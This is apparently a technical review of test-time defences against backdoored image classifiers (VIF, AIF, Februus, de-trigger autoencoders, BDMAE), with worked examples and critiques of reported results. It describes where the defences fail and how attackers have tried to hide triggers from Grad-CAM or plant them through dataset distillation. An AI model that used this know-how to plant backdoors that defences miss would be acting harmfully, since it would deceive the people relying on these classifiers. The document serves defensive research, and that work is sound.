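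Some of the attack success on CelebA comes from ordinary mistakes, because the classifier is only about 79% accurate without any trigger. If its errors were spread evenly over the seven wrong labels, it would assign the target label to about 3% of the images. Its errors may well be concentrated on similar classes, so it is unclear how many of the remaining successes come from triggers.

The filters often disable triggers without removing them. In the filtered images that Do and colleagues inspected, the BadNet+ and input-aware triggers were mostly still present but blurred. This fits the earlier finding that a trigger can fail once it no longer closely matches the one used in training.

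A defender who has the weights and labelled images could also repair the classifier. Do and colleagues compared their filters with one repair method, Neural Attention Distillation, which fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on clean images and then trains the original to match the copy's internal attention patterns. On CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy by only 2.5 to 3.9 points and cut attack success to below 2% for every attack except BadNet+, where 35.7% remained. Its recovery loss was much higher than AIF's for the patches and both kinds of blending (41.7 points against 9.0 for BadNet+), but slightly lower for WaNet and clearly lower for the input-aware attack. The main advantage of filtering over repair is therefore that the classifier labels triggered images correctly across a wider range of attacks.

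All these results come from the filters' inventors. Yu and colleagues compare SemPurify with five other purification methods, but not with VIF or AIF. They object to another learned filter because it needs clean data from the same distribution as the classifier's images, which a black-box defender rarely has. The same objection applies to both VIF and AIF.

### What each loss term contributes

Do and colleagues also trained one autoencoder on reconstruction error alone, as in the 2017 defence, and another on reconstruction error plus the classification term. VIF uses both terms and adds the KL term. The table gives attack success rates for the triggers on which the versions differ most.

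| Trigger and dataset | Reconstruction only | With classification term | With KL term too (VIF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image blending, CIFAR-10 | 35.9% | 37.5% | 10.5% |
| Image blending, GTSRB | 52.6% | 52.3% | 12.1% |
| Image blending, CelebA | 73.6% | 59.4% | 14.3% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| WaNet, GTSRB | 62.3% | 9.8% | 3.7% |
| WaNet, CelebA | 76.5% | 15.2% | 8.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the classification term against warps and from the KL term against blended pictures. For BadNet+ patches on CIFAR-10, reconstruction alone was enough, with 2.7% attack success.

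The classification term helps surprisingly much against WaNet, given that F is trained only on clean images. A possible explanation is that the slight blur of the reconstruction affects the WaNet classifier much as a warp does, so that even clean images get the target label, an error the classification term penalises. Consistent with this, reconstruction alone lowered the WaNet classifier's clean accuracy on GTSRB by 10.7 points, but lowered that of classifiers with other backdoors by at most 0.4.

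These figures are also a reason to doubt the low success rate for WaNet in the CLIP tests. Compression alone is not a reliable defence against warps.

### Where the filters did worst

With a single target label, VIF did worst against blended pictures, as expected from the linear case for triggers that resemble image content. Blended pictures also had the highest attack success rate against AIF, 18.4% on CelebA.

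Both filters did much worse on MNIST against all-to-all attacks, which use every class as a target. Attack success was still 49.7% for BadNet+ and 63.6% for the input-aware attack with VIF, and 19.3% and 23.9% with AIF. With one target label, all four figures were at most 3.8%. Do and colleagues give no reason for the difference. They conclude that the filters perform well against all-to-all attacks, but the chart in their main text covers only CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, where attack success with VIF was at most 6.3%, and the MNIST results are in the appendix. This exception is serious because attacks with several target labels were one of the two problems the filters were meant to solve.

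Large triggers mainly affect recovery. On CIFAR-10, Do and colleagues enlarged the BadNet+ patches to 23 pixels wide, covering just over half of the image. Attack success was still only 7.2% with VIF, but rose to 28.1% with AIF. Both had a recovery loss of about 78 points, because too little of the original image remained to rebuild it.

### Comparing the labels before and after filtering

Do and colleagues propose Filtering-then-Contrasting to avoid losing accuracy on clean images. The classifier labels both the original image and the filtered one. If the labels agree, the system returns that label. Otherwise, it treats the image as containing a trigger and rejects it.

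Rejection is essential to this scheme because returning the filtered label whenever the two labels disagree would give the same result as always returning the filtered label. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's TRIM also compares labels before and after changing an image, but it still returns a label when they differ.

Rejecting triggered images means the system no longer recovers their true labels. On CIFAR-10, AIF alone lets the classifier label between 83% and 89% of triggered images correctly, and rejection loses all of these except the few whose true label is the target label. Rejection makes more sense for large triggers, where filtering recovers few true labels anyway. With the 23-pixel patches, the VIF version missed 6.8% of triggered images and rejected 14.1% of clean ones.

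Do and colleagues say that false alarms reduce only throughput, not accuracy. That is true only if rejected images do not count. For the CIFAR-10 classifier without a backdoor, their figures imply the following results on 1,000 clean images:

| | Correct | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 947 | 53 | 0 |
| VIF alone | 869 | 131 | 0 |
| VIF with comparison | 824–869 | 8–53 | 123 |

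The comparison cannot produce more correct labels than VIF alone, because it returns a correct label only when the filtered image also gets that label. It turns many wrong answers into rejections, which is useful if someone can check the rejected images.

False alarms were most common on CelebA. On the classifier without a backdoor, the VIF version rejected 17.7% of clean images and the AIF version 20.2%, although filtering alone lowered accuracy by only 3.7 and 5.0 points. Both versions reject an image whenever filtering changes its label, even if the original label was wrong. A classifier with 79% accuracy probably has many borderline images whose labels change easily.

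## Generative adversarial networks and image-to-image translation

VIF and AIF redraw every pixel, which lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than four points. A defence that cuts out only the suspicious region can leave the rest of the image unchanged, but it needs a model that can fill the hole convincingly. Februus, a defence from 2019, fills it with a generative adversarial network (GAN).

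### How a GAN learns to fill a hole

*Backdoor Training Paradigm in Generative Adversarial Networks* describes a GAN as a generator that learns what the training data looks like and a discriminator that tells generated data from real data. The two networks train in turn. The discriminator learns to give real images higher scores than generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that score higher. For inpainting, the generator fills a hole in an input image.

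Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, trained their GAN on clean images without labels. They covered regions of random size and position with grey and had the generator G restore them. Its loss for an image x is, in simplified form,

L_G = ‖M ⊙ (x̃ − x)‖ − γ [D_global(x̃) + D_local(x̃)]

The mask M is 1 inside the hole and 0 elsewhere, x̃ = G(x, M) is the filled image, and γ balances the two parts. The first part is the reconstruction error inside the hole. The second contains the scores of two discriminators, one for the whole image and one for only the filled region.

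Training on reconstruction error alone tends to produce blurry fillings. If a hidden pixel is equally likely to have brightness 0 or 200, predicting 100 gives the lowest mean squared error, even though the pixel never has that value. A discriminator can detect such averaged values and give them low scores, which pushes the generator towards sharper content.

Sharp content can still be wrong. The discriminators reward eyes that look real, whether or not they match those of the person in the photograph. Such errors matter little for the red border of a stop sign but could matter a great deal for face recognition.

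### Februus step by step

Februus processes every incoming image in the same way:

1. The classifier labels the image, and a method called Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the regions that contributed most to that label.
2. Februus rescales the heat map to run from 0 to 1, cuts out every region above a threshold, and puts grey in its place.
3. The GAN fills the grey region.
4. The classifier labels the filled image, and the system returns this second label.

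Grad-CAM works with the classifier's feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position. Let y be the classifier's score for the label it chose. For each feature map aᵢ, Grad-CAM calculates how much y would change with a small change at each position and averages these gradients into a weight αᵢ. The heat map is

H = ReLU(Σᵢ αᵢ aᵢ)

The ReLU keeps only the evidence in favour of the label. Computing the gradients requires access to the classifier's weights, so Februus is a white-box defence.

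In a made-up example, a classifier computes two feature maps for a stop sign, each on a two-by-two grid. One map responds to the sign's lettering and the other to a sticker that serves as the trigger. With the sticker, the classifier outputs "speed limit", and the weights are 0.1 for the lettering and 0.5 for the sticker. Without it, the classifier outputs "stop", and the lettering has a weight of 0.5.

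```
                  lettering    sticker     heat map     rescaled
with sticker        4  3        0  0       0.4  0.3     0.2  0.15
                    0  0        0  4       0    2.0     0    1

without sticker     4  3        0  0       2.0  1.5     1    0.75
                    0  0        0  0       0    0       0    0
```

At a threshold of 0.7, Februus removes only the sticker from the triggered image, but it removes both upper cells of the clean image, which contain all the lettering. The clean image loses its most informative region because, without a trigger, the content itself is the strongest evidence for the label. Raising the threshold to 0.8 preserves one of the two cells, but Februus still removes the more important one. Rescaling always sets the highest value to 1, so Februus removes part of every image, even one without a trigger.

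Doan and colleagues set the threshold once for each task, choosing the largest removal that lowered accuracy on held-out clean images by less than 2%. The thresholds were 0.5 for Belgian traffic signs, 0.7 for CIFAR-10 and faces, and 0.8 for German traffic signs. Setting the threshold requires correct labels, although training the GAN does not.

### The original tests

Doan and colleagues used triggers that could plausibly appear in a real scene: a flower on CIFAR-10 images, a Post-it note on the German traffic signs in GTSRB, a flower sticker on the Belgian traffic signs in BTSR, and a flag badge on the shirt or a tattoo on the face in photographs of 170 people from VGGFace2. Without the defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

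| Dataset | CA without Februus | CA with Februus | BA with Februus | ASR with Februus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 90.18% | 90.08% | 0.25% |
| GTSRB | 96.78% | 95.13% | 96.64% | 0.00% |
| BTSR | 97.04% | 95.60% | 96.98% | 0.12% |
| VGGFace2 | 91.86% | 91.79% | 91.78% | 0.00% |

These results are much better than those of the whole-image filters, with almost no loss of accuracy on either kind of image. Filling in the removed region accounts for a good part of the improvement, since cutting it out without restoring it lowered accuracy by as much as 10%.

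With Februus, the classifier was more accurate on triggered traffic signs than on clean ones, by 1.5 points on GTSRB and 1.4 on BTSR. This is because, as in the stop sign example, the trigger draws the heat map away from the content, so the cut does less damage.

Large triggers hide content that the GAN then has to generate. When Doan and colleagues enlarged the Post-it note on GTSRB, accuracy began to fall once the note covered more than 14% of the image. At 25% coverage, ASR was still only 1.93%, but BA had dropped to 80.61%.

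Februus is also fast. The slowest case, face recognition with a 16-layer network, added 29.86 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card.

### Attacks designed to defeat Februus

On the face recognition task, Doan and colleagues also tried backdoors with several triggers. ASR was 0.01% when two different flag badges had the same target label, 0.04% when different triggers had different targets, and 0.32% when the trigger consisted of separate pieces.

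A partial backdoor, whose trigger is meant to work only on images from certain classes (here 50 of the 170 people), was harder to stop. Februus cut ASR on these people from 97.95% to 15.24%, with a BA of 83.61%. Doan and colleagues could have lowered ASR further, but accuracy would have fallen. They do not explain why this backdoor is more resistant. The classifier has to recognise both the badge and the person wearing it, so perhaps the heat map divides its weight between the two and the removed region misses part of the badge.

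An attacker who controls training can also try to hide the trigger from Grad-CAM. Doan and colleagues added to the classifier's training loss a penalty that grew with the size of the heat map on poisoned images. On BTSR, a weak penalty had little or no effect on trigger removal. A strong one lowered the attack's success rate and the classifier's accuracy, and reduced the classifier's average confidence to below 20%, which a defender could notice. They also tried to misdirect the heat map by adding noise to the whole image, but noise strong enough to do this also made the classifier ignore the trigger.

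These results suggest that hiding a trigger from Grad-CAM weakens the backdoor, because whatever makes the backdoor work also makes the trigger visible in the gradients. But the same researchers designed both the defence and the attacks, and they report figures for the hidden-trigger training on only one dataset. A determined attacker might find a better compromise between hiding the trigger and keeping the backdoor effective.

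### The re-test

Sun and colleagues compared BDMAE with Februus, using the Februus GANs that Doan and colleagues had released. They omitted ImageNet because no Februus GAN was available for it.

They also replaced the Grad-CAM heat map, which had given them trouble on deeper classifiers, with two later variants. XGrad-CAM gives more weight to gradients at positions where the feature map is active, and Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted average of the positive gradients.

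Sun and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on the threshold and on the layer that supplied the feature maps. They chose the best layer for each type of classifier, then tried thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and reported the result with the highest sum of CA and BA. Choosing the threshold this way favours Februus, since a real defender could not measure BA. Each cell below lists the XGrad-CAM figure first and the Grad-CAM++ figure second.

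| Dataset and classifier | CA without defence | CA with Februus | BA with Februus | ASR with Februus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, ResNet-50 | 95.5% | 65.5% / 63.1% | 89.5% / 89.4% | 5.8% / 5.9% |
| VGGFace2, VGG-16 | 91.5% | 81.3% / 80.5% | 75.6% / 77.1% | 17.7% / 16.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.8% | 91.0% / 88.0% | 83.9% / 88.4% | 11.0% / 6.1% |

With ResNet-50, Februus labelled about 89% of triggered faces correctly but only about 65% of clean ones. This gap of at least 24 points is much larger than the small advantage for triggered images in the original traffic-sign tests. The explanation may be the same as in the stop sign example. A small icon in a photograph produces a compact peak in the heat map, while the evidence for a person's identity probably extends over much of the face. Februus then removes the features that distinguish this person from the other 169, and the GAN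 replaces them with a plausible face that may resemble someone else's.

Choosing another of the three tested thresholds would not have easily solved this. The highest sum of CA and BA for ResNet-50 was 155, so if one of the three had kept CA within two points of 95.5%, as the original selection rule requires, its BA could have been at most 61.5%.

The VGG-16 results are the closest to a direct check, since Doan and colleagues used the same type of network on VGGFace2. They reported a CA and a BA of almost 92% and an ASR of zero. In the re-test, CA was about 11 points lower, and roughly one in six triggered images still got the target label. With XGrad-CAM, 75.6% of triggered images got their true label, 17.7% got the target label, and about 7% got another wrong label. Most failures on triggered images therefore seem to come from missed triggers rather than poor filling.

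Several differences could explain the gap. Sun and colleagues used different heat maps, and their triggers were small patches and icons rather than the badges and tattoos that Doan and colleagues had used. They also selected 170 people at random, so they may have tested the GAN on people whose photographs were not in its training data.

The re-test on CIFAR-10 appears to confirm the original figures for the small network that Doan and colleagues used, but the figures do not hold for other networks. With the small network, BA was 90.0% with XGrad-CAM and 91.2% with Grad-CAM++, and ASR was 2.7% and 1.5%. With VGG-16, BA was 45.7% with XGrad-CAM and 77.5% with Grad-CAM++, so changing only the heat-map method changed BA by almost 32 points.

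Scattered triggers were also harder to remove than the original test with separate pieces had suggested. On CIFAR-10, the label-consistent trigger in the four corners still succeeded 33.9% of the time with XGrad-CAM and 10.4% with Grad-CAM++. The input-aware trigger succeeded 68.1% of the time with XGrad-CAM and 35.9% with Grad-CAM++. A heat map that peaks at one fragment can leave the others below the threshold.

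### Translators trained on pairs of images

A defender can avoid heat maps altogether by training a network to turn triggered images into clean ones. This is a form of image-to-image translation, in which a network learns from pairs that show the same image before and after some change. The defender takes clean images, adds triggers to copies of them, and trains the translator T to undo the addition. A natural loss for n clean images is

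L = Σᵢ ( ‖T(Φ(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖² + ‖T(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖² )

Φ adds the simulated trigger, as in the earlier formula for local triggers. The first term trains T to remove the trigger, and the second trains it to leave clean images unchanged. The 2017 autoencoder's loss has only the second kind of term. A paired translator learns to remove triggers directly, so it does not need a bottleneck to remove them.

*Defending Deep Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attack by Using De-Trigger Autoencoder* (Kwon, 2025) uses an autoencoder to remove the trigger and compares the classifier's labels before and after. If the label changes, the system treats the image as containing a trigger.

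| Dataset | Triggered images detected | Accuracy on legitimate images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) | 82.3% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 91.2% |

Between 8.5% and 17.7% of triggered images thus go undetected. The detection rate also differs from BA, because the label can change from the target label to another wrong one. These figures support the method as a detector but do not show how well it restores the true label.

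*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tests a de-trigger autoencoder. Dataset distillation condenses a large training set into a few synthetic images, and an attack called DOORPING plants a backdoor during this process by repeatedly adjusting the trigger. According to the paper, the autoencoder learns from clean images and copies with the trigger added, so the defender must know the trigger's pattern and location. The defence still failed against DOORPING because it could not suppress the trigger without losing accuracy. In most cases it did worse than an autoencoder trained only to remove random noise. The de-trigger autoencoder had presumably trained on the real trigger, so it failed under conditions that favour the defender.

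In practice the defender must guess the trigger, and a wrong guess can make the translator useless. Suppose the translator is trained on MNIST digits with one bright pixel added in the bottom right corner. That pixel is black in every genuine digit, so the translator can reduce the loss above to zero by always painting it black and copying the other 783 pixels. This removes the expected trigger perfectly. But if the attacker has put the bright pixel in the top left corner, the translator copies it along with the digit.

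A real network may generalise somewhat further than this, especially if the simulated triggers vary in shape, colour and position. AIF trains on simulated triggers that it learns from the suspect classifier, but it struggled with patches far larger than those triggers.

Februus handles unfamiliar triggers by greying out the suspicious region before the GAN restores it, so the GAN's task is the same whatever the trigger looked like. The GAN is trained on grey regions of many sizes and positions. The method works only if the heat map finds the trigger, whereas an image-to-image translator doesn't need the trigger's location at test time.

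### Other GAN purifiers

Few other GAN purifiers for backdoored classifiers exist. *ODPure* (2026), a paper on purifying inputs to object detectors, describes combining Grad-CAM with generative inpainting as an early approach that suits visible patches but may fail against subtle triggers spread over the whole image. Yu and colleagues' overview of test-time purification names several methods built on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, but none built on a GAN.

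GANs have been used for longer against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead a classifier that has no backdoor, than against backdoors. *AEGIS*, a paper on detecting adversarial examples, gives Defense-GAN as the main example of such a defence. Defense-GAN searches for the generator input z whose output G(z) is closest to the incoming image, then passes G(z) to the classifier. With a backdoored classifier, this should remove any trigger or real image detail that the generator cannot reproduce. According to *AEGIS*, reconstruction methods are often slow, introduce visible errors and work less well against adversarial patches, so they may also work poorly against patch triggers.

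Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *DeepSweep*, also change the input before classification, but they apply fixed image transformations, not a learned translator.

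## How BDMAE finds and replaces a trigger with a masked autoencoder

BDMAE (Blind Defense with Masked AutoEncoder) uses one public model to both locate and replace a trigger. It needs only the classifier's predicted label, so it can protect a classifier that runs behind a cloud service. Februus, by contrast, needs the classifier's weights to locate the trigger and a separately trained GAN to fill in the removed region. Sun and colleagues used a downloaded masked autoencoder, already pretrained on a large collection of photographs, without training it further. They kept the same settings in all their experiments because a defender who receives one test image at a time cannot tune them reliably.

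### Predicting three quarters of an image from the rest

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, trained networks to restore images after hiding random patches of them. The version in BDMAE divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches, or tokens, each 16 by 16 pixels. At the usual masking ratio of 75%, a mask hides 147 of the 196 tokens. The encoder processes only the 49 visible tokens. A much smaller decoder then combines the encoder's output with placeholders for the hidden tokens and reconstructs the whole image.

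He et al. found that hiding three quarters of an image's tokens makes reconstruction hard enough to be useful. If only a few tokens were missing, the network could presumably fill each gap by continuing the colours around it. To reconstruct a horse that is three quarters hidden, it has to learn what horses usually look like.

BDMAE keeps the original pixels wherever the mask leaves them visible. For an image x and a token mask m, which is 1 at hidden tokens and 0 elsewhere, the restoration is

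R(x, m) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ G(x, m)

Here G(x, m) is the masked autoencoder's prediction. Small images have to be resized for the masked autoencoder. For example, BDMAE enlarges a CIFAR-10 image from 32 to 224 pixels wide, then shrinks the prediction back to 32 before combining it with the original, so the resizing does not blur the visible parts.

BDMAE relies on triggers being hard to predict from the surrounding content. When the mask covers the whole trigger, there is an even stronger reason to expect the trigger to disappear. The encoder receives only visible tokens, and these are the same in the clean image x and its triggered version Φ(x). It follows that

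R(Φ(x), m) = R(x, m)

When the mask hides the whole trigger, BDMAE restores the triggered image exactly as it would the clean one, apart from a little colour that may leak into neighbouring tokens when it enlarges a small image. The 2017 autoencoder can't guarantee this, because its encoder receives the trigger and the defence depends on the narrow code to lose it. BDMAE can't guarantee it either when the trigger is only partly hidden, because the visible part reaches the encoder and the prediction may continue a line or a coloured square into the hidden tokens.

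### The search problem

For a defender who sees only labels, Sun and colleagues reject covering one part of the image after another to see whether the label changes. They argue that there are too many places to try, and that covering only part of a complex trigger may not disable it.

A 224-by-224 image contains about 635 million rectangles. Using tokens instead of pixels reduces this to 11,025, which is still far too many to query for one image, and a rectangle may not fit the trigger anyway.

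Large random masks make the search much shorter, because a mask that hides 147 of 196 tokens has a good chance of covering a small trigger wherever it is. If the image shows a horse, the masked autoencoder fills in enough of the horse for the classifier to recognise it, so a changed label is evidence that the mask has hidden a trigger. A plain grey mask would not provide this evidence, because hiding three quarters of the horse would change the label whether or not the image had a trigger.

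BDMAE scores every token for how likely it is to belong to a trigger, refines the scores with more targeted masks, and replaces the tokens with the highest scores.

### Step 1: two score maps from 25 random masks

BDMAE first gets the classifier's label ŷ for the unaltered image. It then draws five groups of five random masks, restores the image with each mask, and gets the classifier's label for each restoration. It uses these 25 restorations to produce two maps, each with one score per token.

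#### The image score

The image score measures how much the original differs from what the masked autoencoder predicts. To get a predicted value for every pixel, BDMAE fuses the five restorations in a group. At each pixel it averages only the restorations whose masks hid that pixel:

F = Σᵢ (x̃ᵢ ⊙ mᵢ) ⊘ Σᵢ mᵢ

Here x̃ᵢ is the restoration made with mask mᵢ, and ⊘ means division pixel by pixel. Suppose a trigger has turned a pixel white, with a brightness of 255. Four of the five masks hide the pixel, and the autoencoder predicts 98, 104, 101 and 97 for it. The fused value is the average of these predictions, 100. The fifth restoration still contains the original 255, but this does not count toward the average because the fifth mask is 0 at that pixel.

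This requires every token to be hidden by at least one mask in each group. With random masks, a given token would stay visible in all five with a probability of 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. With 196 tokens, about one group in six would therefore leave at least one token unhidden. Sun and colleagues adjust the sampling so that the masks in each group together cover the whole image.

BDMAE then compares the fused image with the original using the structural similarity index measure (SSIM). For two small windows u and v from the same place in two images,

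SSIM(u, v) = [(2μᵤμᵥ + c₁)(2σᵤᵥ + c₂)] / [(μᵤ² + μᵥ² + c₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + c₂)]

The values μᵤ and μᵥ are the mean brightnesses of the windows, σᵤ² and σᵥ² their variances, and σᵤᵥ their covariance, which is positive when the same pixels are brighter than average in both windows. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. An SSIM of 1 means the windows are identical, 0 means they have no similarity, and −1 means light and dark are reversed. Sun and colleagues use an 11-by-11 window that gives most of the weight to the central pixels, so its effective size is about 5 by 5.

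A two-by-two window is enough to show how the measure reacts to a trigger:

```
restoration      original, no trigger      original, with trigger
102  118              100  120                    0  255
108   92              110   90                  255    0
```

If we leave out c₁ and c₂, the SSIM between the restoration and the original is 0.98 without the trigger and 0.12 with it. Mean brightness has little effect here. The checkerboard trigger lowers the SSIM because it has far more contrast than the restoration and its light and dark areas are arranged differently.

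SSIM is less sensitive to plain differences in brightness. If both windows are flat, one with a brightness of 200 and the other 255, the part of the formula that compares variation equals 1 and the SSIM is still 0.97. This may be one reason Sun and colleagues found white patches hard to detect with the image score.

The image score is one minus the SSIM, shrunk to the 14-by-14 grid and averaged over the five groups:

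Sᵢₘₐ𝓰ₑ = (1/5) Σₒ [1 − resize(SSIM(x, x̃ₒ); 14, 14)]

Here x̃ₒ is the fused image from group o. In the example, the score would be about 0.02 without the trigger and 0.88 with it.

#### The label score

The label score counts how often hiding a token coincides with a change of label:

S_label = (1/25) Σₒ,ᵢ mₒ,ᵢ × [ŷₒ,ᵢ ≠ ŷ]

The bracket is 1 if the restoration made with mask mₒ,ᵢ gets a different label from the original image, and 0 otherwise. A token's score is the share of the 25 masks that hid the token and changed the label. If 18 masks hid a token and 7 of those changed the label, its score is 7/25 = 0.28.

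The score counts any change in the predicted label, even to a wrong one, because the defender does not know the true label. For example, if the backdoored classifier labels a triggered image of a horse "truck", the restored image adds to the score whether the classifier labels it "horse" or "deer".

### Why the label score weakens as triggers grow

On a CIFAR-10 image, each token covers about 2.3 pixels (32/14) in each direction. A 3-by-3-pixel patch therefore touches two or three tokens in each direction, or 4, 6 or 9 in total, depending on its position. It touches 4 in the corner, where attackers often put it.

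A random mask hides each token with a probability of 0.75. It hides all 4 with a probability of about 0.75⁴, or 0.32, and all 9 with a probability of about 0.75⁹, or 0.08. (Each mask hides exactly 147 tokens, so the exact values are slightly lower, 0.31 and 0.07.) The same calculation for square patches of other sizes in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image gives:

| Patch width | Tokens touched | Chance that one mask hides them all | Expected number of such masks out of 25 |
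|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 1 | 0.75 | 18.8 |
| 3 pixels | 4 | 0.32 | 7.9 |
| 5 pixels | 9 | 0.08 | 1.9 |
| 7 pixels | 16 | 0.01 | 0.3 |

The chance that none of the 25 masks completely covers the largest patch is almost 80%. These numbers are too pessimistic when hiding part of a trigger disables it, as it often did for the fragile corner squares that Li and colleagues tested. But with the label score alone, Sun and colleagues still measured a drop in backdoored accuracy from 90.4% for a checkerboard one pixel wide to 35.2% for one seven pixels wide.

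The image score has the opposite weakness, because a single odd pixel makes little difference to an SSIM window of about 25 pixels, while a large, detailed trigger lowers the SSIM over many tokens. The score also doesn't require any mask to hide the whole trigger. When a mask hides one token of a four-token patch, it also hides the other three only about 42% of the time, so many predictions come from an image in which part of the trigger is visible. But a partial or blurred copy of a trigger still differs from the original, and the fused image averages several predictions.

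Using both scores lets BDMAE handle a wider range of trigger sizes than either score alone. The two scores also have different errors. Fine detail such as wheel spokes can produce a high image score because the masked autoencoder blurs it, but hiding the spokes is unlikely to change the label.

### Why the first scores are too noisy to use

The patch in the corner touches 4 tokens. If the label changes only when a mask hides all 4, it changes for about 8 of the 25 masks. Each trigger token is hidden by all 8 of these masks, so its label score is 8/25 = 0.32. A clean token is hidden by about 6 of the 8, so its score is about 6/25 = 0.24.

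The difference is small, and chance can easily erase it. The probability that a clean token is also hidden in all 8 masks is 0.75⁸, or about 10%, so about 19 of the 192 clean tokens would have exactly the same label score as the 4 trigger tokens. Replacing every token that has the top score would remove the trigger, but also a good deal of the picture, and most of the replaced tokens would be scattered over the content.

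More random masks would reduce this noise, but each one requires another restoration and another query. BDMAE instead uses the scores it already has to choose better masks.

### Step 2: refining the scores

BDMAE refines each map separately in ten rounds. It adjusts only the L tokens with the highest scores and leaves the others as they are. For the image map, L is the number of tokens with a score of at least 0.2. For the label map, L is the sum of all the scores. That sum has a simple meaning, because each mask that changes the label adds 1/25 to 147 tokens:

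L = 147 × (share of the 25 masks that changed the label)

In the example with 8 such masks, L is 47. If no mask changed the label, L is 0, and there is nothing to refine.

Each round works as follows:

1. Start a new mask with the highest-scoring token.
2. Give every other candidate token its current score, plus 0.5 if it is directly above, below, left or right of a token already in the mask. Multiply the result by a random number between 0 and 1, and add the token with the highest product to the mask.
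3. Repeat the second step until the mask contains half of the L tokens.
4. Restore the image with this mask and ask the classifier for the label.
5. If the label differs from the original one, add 0.05 to the score of every token in the mask and subtract 0.05 from the other half of the L tokens. If the label is the same, do the opposite.

The bonus of 0.5 makes the masks grow as connected regions. It raises a neighbouring token with a score of 0.2 to 0.7 before the random factor is applied, while a distant token with a score of 0.3 stays at 0.3. With the random factor, the neighbour ranks higher of the two 79% of the time. Occasionally the random factor leads to the distant token being chosen, so the masks vary from round to round.

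Connected masks matter because the update raises the scores of the trigger tokens whenever they all lie on the same side of the mask. If the mask covers all 4 trigger tokens, the label changes and their scores rise. If all 4 are in the unmasked half, the label stays the same and their scores still rise, because the update then adds 0.05 to every token outside the mask.

If the mask splits the trigger, the part outside keeps the backdoor active and the label does not change. The trigger tokens inside the mask then lose 0.05 when their scores should rise. Dividing the 47 tokens at random would put all 4 trigger tokens on the same side in only about 11% of rounds. A mask that grows by adding adjacent tokens should keep them together much more often. When Sun and colleagues removed the bonus, accuracy fell on images with input-aware triggers, whose curves run through many tokens.

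In the ideal case, the trigger is on one side in all ten rounds, so each trigger token gains 0.5 and its label score rises from 0.32 to 0.82. A clean token gains when it is on the same side as the trigger and loses when it is not, so its gains and losses largely cancel. The average score over the L tokens does not change when the two halves are equal, but the gap between the scores of trigger and clean tokens becomes much wider.

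BDMAE also uses the classifier's labels to refine the image map, which helps with large triggers. Random masks almost never hide all 16 tokens of the seven-pixel patch. A mask that starts at the token with the highest image score and spreads to its neighbours is much more likely to. BDMAE then uses the label to check whether the high-scoring region contains the trigger.

This feedback helps BDMAE target whatever activates the backdoor, which is not always everything the attacker added. In one example from Sun and colleagues, an input-aware trigger was a set of coloured lines on a picture of a dog. BDMAE removed the red line but left the blue one, and the classifier labelled the picture correctly.

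### Step 3: replacing the suspicious tokens

BDMAE averages the two refined maps to get the final score, S = (S_image + S_label)/2, and replaces tokens that score above a threshold. Because the best threshold varies between triggers and between images, it uses five (0.6, 0.55, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4), each giving one mask and one restoration. A lower threshold masks every token that a higher one does, and possibly more.

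BDMAE combines the five restorations with the same averaging formula as in the first step. A token that exceeds all five thresholds gets the average of five predictions, and one that exceeds only the lowest gets a single prediction. Tokens below 0.4 keep their original pixels. Here are four made-up tokens from the horse with a trigger in the corner:

| Token | Image score | Label score | Final score S | Predictions averaged |
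|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 5 |
| Next to the trigger | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 2 |
| Edge of the horse's ear | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0, stays original |
| Plain sky | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0, stays original |

The masked autoencoder restored the ear badly, so the ear has a higher image score than the token next to the trigger. BDMAE still keeps the ear because hiding it rarely changed the label.

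Because BDMAE averages the maps, if the label map is zero everywhere, as it can be for a large trigger, a token needs an image score of at least 0.8 to be replaced. Refinement can add up to 0.5 over ten rounds, so a trigger token that starts at 0.3 can still reach 0.8, but only if refinement consistently raises its score.

The five thresholds do not suit every image, because image scores are higher on larger photographs even where there is no trigger. On photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the SSIM window covers fine details and small pieces of background that the masked autoencoder often fails to reproduce. On 32-by-32 images, the same window covers a much larger part of the scene, which the restoration usually matches better.

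To compensate, BDMAE counts the tokens that reach the lowest threshold. If there are more than 49, or 25% of the image, it raises all five thresholds in small steps until the count is 49 or lower. Sun and colleagues justify the limit by assuming that a trigger does not dominate the image. The limit also caps the damage when the scores are wrong, because at least three quarters of the original tokens always remain.

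Refinement makes the exact thresholds matter less. When Sun and colleagues replaced the five thresholds with a single fixed one, only a narrow range of values worked well before refinement, and that range differed from task to task. After refinement the range was wider, so the same value could work for different datasets.

### What it costs to label one image

The published algorithm and its default settings imply the following work for each image:

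| Stage | Restorations by the masked autoencoder | Queries to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Label of the original image | 0 | 1 |
| 25 random masks | 25 | 25 |
| Ten rounds on the image map | 10 | 10 |
| Ten rounds on the label map | 10 | 10 |
| Restorations at five thresholds | 5 | 0 |
| Label of the purified image | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 47 |

Februus queries the classifier twice and runs its GAN once. A customer who pays a cloud service per prediction would pay 47 times as much with BDMAE as without a defence, plus the cost of running the masked autoencoder.

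The delay can be less than 47 times as long, because some steps can run in parallel. The 25 random masks do not depend on one another, so a defender can process them simultaneously, and the same is true of the five final restorations. The ten refinement rounds on each map must run in sequence, because each new mask depends on the updated scores, but the two maps can be refined in parallel.

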